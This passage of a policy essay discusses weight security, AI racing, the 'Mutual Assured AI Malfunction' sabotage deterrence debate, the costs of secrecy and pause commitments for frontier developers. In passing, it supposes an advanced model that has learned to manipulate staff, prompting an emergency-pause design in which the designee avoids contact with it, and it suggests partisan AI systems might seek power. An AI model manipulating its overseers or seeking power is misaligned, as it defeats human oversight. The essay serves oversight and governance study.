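Security can also make each side less certain how advanced the other is. In one online discussion, a participant argued that such uncertainty makes rivals race harder. Suppose two countries are level, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If that possibility alarms them, each will invest more, and the other will notice and do the same. The participant thought it might be best for major nations to have access to one another's models.

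The same participant compared this with counting nuclear warheads, which also reassures a cautious government. Someone else objected that stealing a rival's model, unlike counting its warheads, gives you the model, which may help you build a better one. The leader could instead let its rival send questions to its best model without handing over the weights. The rival would still have to be sure that this was the leader's best model and that nobody had made it look weaker.

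### When strong security arrives

Another participant replied that companies build these models mainly for commercial reasons and that the risk of theft does little to discourage them. Events in 2026 support this. Leading American companies were competing intensely even though IFP judged that they could not keep out well-resourced state attackers. If the risk of theft strongly discouraged development, it should already have slowed them.

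The participant thought the real choice was when strong security would arrive. Late security is the worst case, because it protects models only after the United States has lost its lead. In his example, a company with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it at once. The US government then secures the company. Later models are safe from theft, but China can now do research much faster, so the United States races to stay ahead. If strong security had been in place before the first theft, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

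The same discussion gives a numerical example. The leader has a model that can automate 90% of AI research, and at full speed it would reach superintelligence in eight months. Its rival has a fifth of the computing power, so it would need about 40 months with the same model. Neither side knows these figures precisely, so if the rival has stolen the model, the leader sees a real chance that the rival will finish within about five months and cannot safely slow down. Without the theft, the rival would probably need at least 12 more months to build a similar model, which gives the leader about 17 months. The leader could then devote half its computing power to safety and still finish in 16 months, if progress is proportional to computing power.

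The example shows that security can make it easier for the leader to be cautious, but the leader might still choose not to be. The participant who devised the example worried that a leader working in secret might use its advantage to seize power.

The argument about the prize is therefore fairly weak for companies, which already have strong reasons to race. It is stronger for governments, which care more about their power relative to other states. A government that had not yet made AGI a top priority might do so once it learned that it could no longer steal the result.

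### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that cannot steal a rival's model might try to sabotage the project instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. The others could not rely on its promises, so they would sabotage any project that seemed close to success. If every state expects this, none gains by trying for sole control. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

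The attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The main trigger would be fully autonomous AI research. The plan relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation.

Deterrence by sabotage calls for much weaker security than a long pause by one country would need. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends protecting weights against well-financed terrorist groups, because rogue actors could use a stolen model for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It considers security that could keep out a superpower implausible and does not recommend trying for it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that, for this kind of deterrence to work, security must stop the model from spreading to non-state actors but be weak enough for countries to see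 and sabotage one another's projects. SL5 is meant to keep out the states that would have to carry out the sabotage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* lists a pause among its "high control" options but instead recommends deterrence combined with limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop violations. They think the threat of sabotage could provide that enforcement and push governments to accept inspections. Eventually, several countries might jointly supervise a slow, cautious form of automated AI research.

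Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They write that if a state did so anyway and refused demands for transparency, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. Outsiders could therefore mistake a developer's pause behind strong security for a secret attempt to build superintelligence, because they would see guarded buildings, isolated staff and no new releases.

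In a hypothetical case, a rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is secretly racing rather than paused. The rival expects heavy security at 90% of secretly racing projects and 30% of paused ones, so seeing heavy security should raise its estimate to 43%. If the project then passes an inspection that 95% of paused projects and 10% of racing ones would pass, the estimate falls to 7%. A secure pause therefore needs some visible proof that training has stopped. Inspectors could provide it by counting chips or measuring data traffic, without seeing any model weights.

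### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would be stable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a rival has no obvious point at which to strike. Threats of sabotage may also lack credibility. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might rather risk American dominance than risk attacking an American project.

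They also point out that China could stay close to the United States by stealing its models, in which case neither country would dominate the other. A commenter defending the strategy partly agreed, saying that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. On this view, better protection against theft removes one of a rival's milder responses and could leave it choosing between falling behind and attacking.

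MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a circular step in the plan. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when a rival has crossed the line that would justify sabotage. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet probably affected just 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the author knows of, espionage, cyberattacks and even physical strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. MIRI would set that line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which other countries can monitor more easily.

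Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also think the line can be somewhat vague. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on how governments could misjudge a rival's progress. A government might attack after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new training method that needs few chips. American officials said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets. A company can hardly let foreign spies watch its research without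 exposing its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries the risk of such misjudgements, whether or not states adopt their strategy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence will be temporary because chips and methods keep improving. It also warns that states competing under deterrence would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side, which might make them more likely to seek power.

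Some researchers at RAND would instead reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja would worry that rivals might see some of the same measures as preparations for dominance. The difference between resilience and preparing for dominance matters for a pause, because a developer could protect its safety research against attack and still let inspectors confirm that it was not training a stronger model.

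### What secrecy costs the public

Strong security also hides a project from the public and from researchers who could find its mistakes. METR's work under company confidentiality rules, described earlier, shows how much a small group can miss. A project that confines its staff and bans outside discussion would lose more of this scrutiny while working on its most dangerous models.

The public would also find it hard to tell whether the leader was using its lead for safety. One participant in the online discussion wanted the world to learn almost immediately when a company became able to automate AI research, because public pressure might then force the company to share the benefits and accept limits. Another feared that publicity would increase international tension and attract thieves or terrorists, so he wanted the government to station inspectors permanently in the companies but keep the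 companies' progress secret. Inspectors would help only if the government itself intended to be careful.

Secrecy also concentrates power. A few executives or officials could control a model that no one else had and few people knew about. Even if they first kept it secret to protect it from China, they might later use it against political opponents at home. Theft would weaken their monopoly, but it would give the model to a foreign government or a criminal group, neither of which answers to the public. People who fear a coup more than misaligned AI may therefore want several projects, while those who fear misalignment more may prefer a single project with enough of a lead to pause.

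Developers can protect weights without hiding everything. A policy less drastic than the AI Futures Project's total research transparency would keep the newest methods secret but publish test results, safety plans and how much computing power goes to each purpose.

### Commitments to spend a lead

A safety commitment is more useful if it states in advance what will stop development and who must agree before it resumes, because a general promise to "put safety first" is hard to check. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out rules of this kind for a government-led AGI project, and many of them would also suit a private developer.

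Her project would have checkpoints before and after pretraining, before staff used a new model internally, and before the model gained access to more systems or computing power. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The project could continue only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts voted to allow it. She wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding.

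This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas under weaker rules someone has to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone stops work on it. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that a convincing safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible by the time the project can train one, so she expects pauses to be necessary. By default, the project would use its lead to pause.

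If a member of the technical staff called an emergency pause, a designated colleague would carry it out. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the pause might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, so spies or disgruntled staff could abuse the power only briefly. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can stop production.

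Employees of a secret project need a safe way to object, because they cannot take their concerns to the press. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a process like that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which three people, ideally outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical disagreement. A representative could speak for the objector, who would remain anonymous. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, since current law may require them to show a "substantial and specific danger".

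None of these rules says how much of its lead the developer should use. It could promise to spend a fixed share, after setting aside a reserve:

length of pause = share to spend × (lead − reserve)

A developer with a 12-month lead that kept three months in reserve and promised to use half of the rest for a pause would pause for 4.5 months. Outsiders would need an independent estimate of the lead, because the developer could shorten the pause by exaggerating its rivals' progress. Even a rough number would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a "significant" lead.

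Outsiders could check parts of these commitments without learning how to build the model.

| Commitment | What outsiders could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop large training runs | Chip use and data traffic | Small experiments and work on undeclared chips |
| Spend a set share of computing power on safety | Samples of the logs, examined on site | Whether "safety" work also improves capabilities |
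| Get the board's approval at each stage | The date and result of each vote | Whether leaders put pressure on the board |
| Let staff halt training | Practice drills and the number and length of halts | Concerns that staff were afraid to raise |

The evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies could do much of this work and publish short conclusions. They would need the right to report a broken commitment without the company's permission, because the company could otherwise cite security to keep it secret.

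Governments have the most influence over a developer before it is secure, because reaching SL5 will probably require their help. They could make that help conditional on checkpoints, protection for dissent and outside inspection. A developer that accepted these conditions early would find it harder to abandon them once its models were safe from theft. If the leader also made a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, rivals would lose less by finishing second and have less reason to race.
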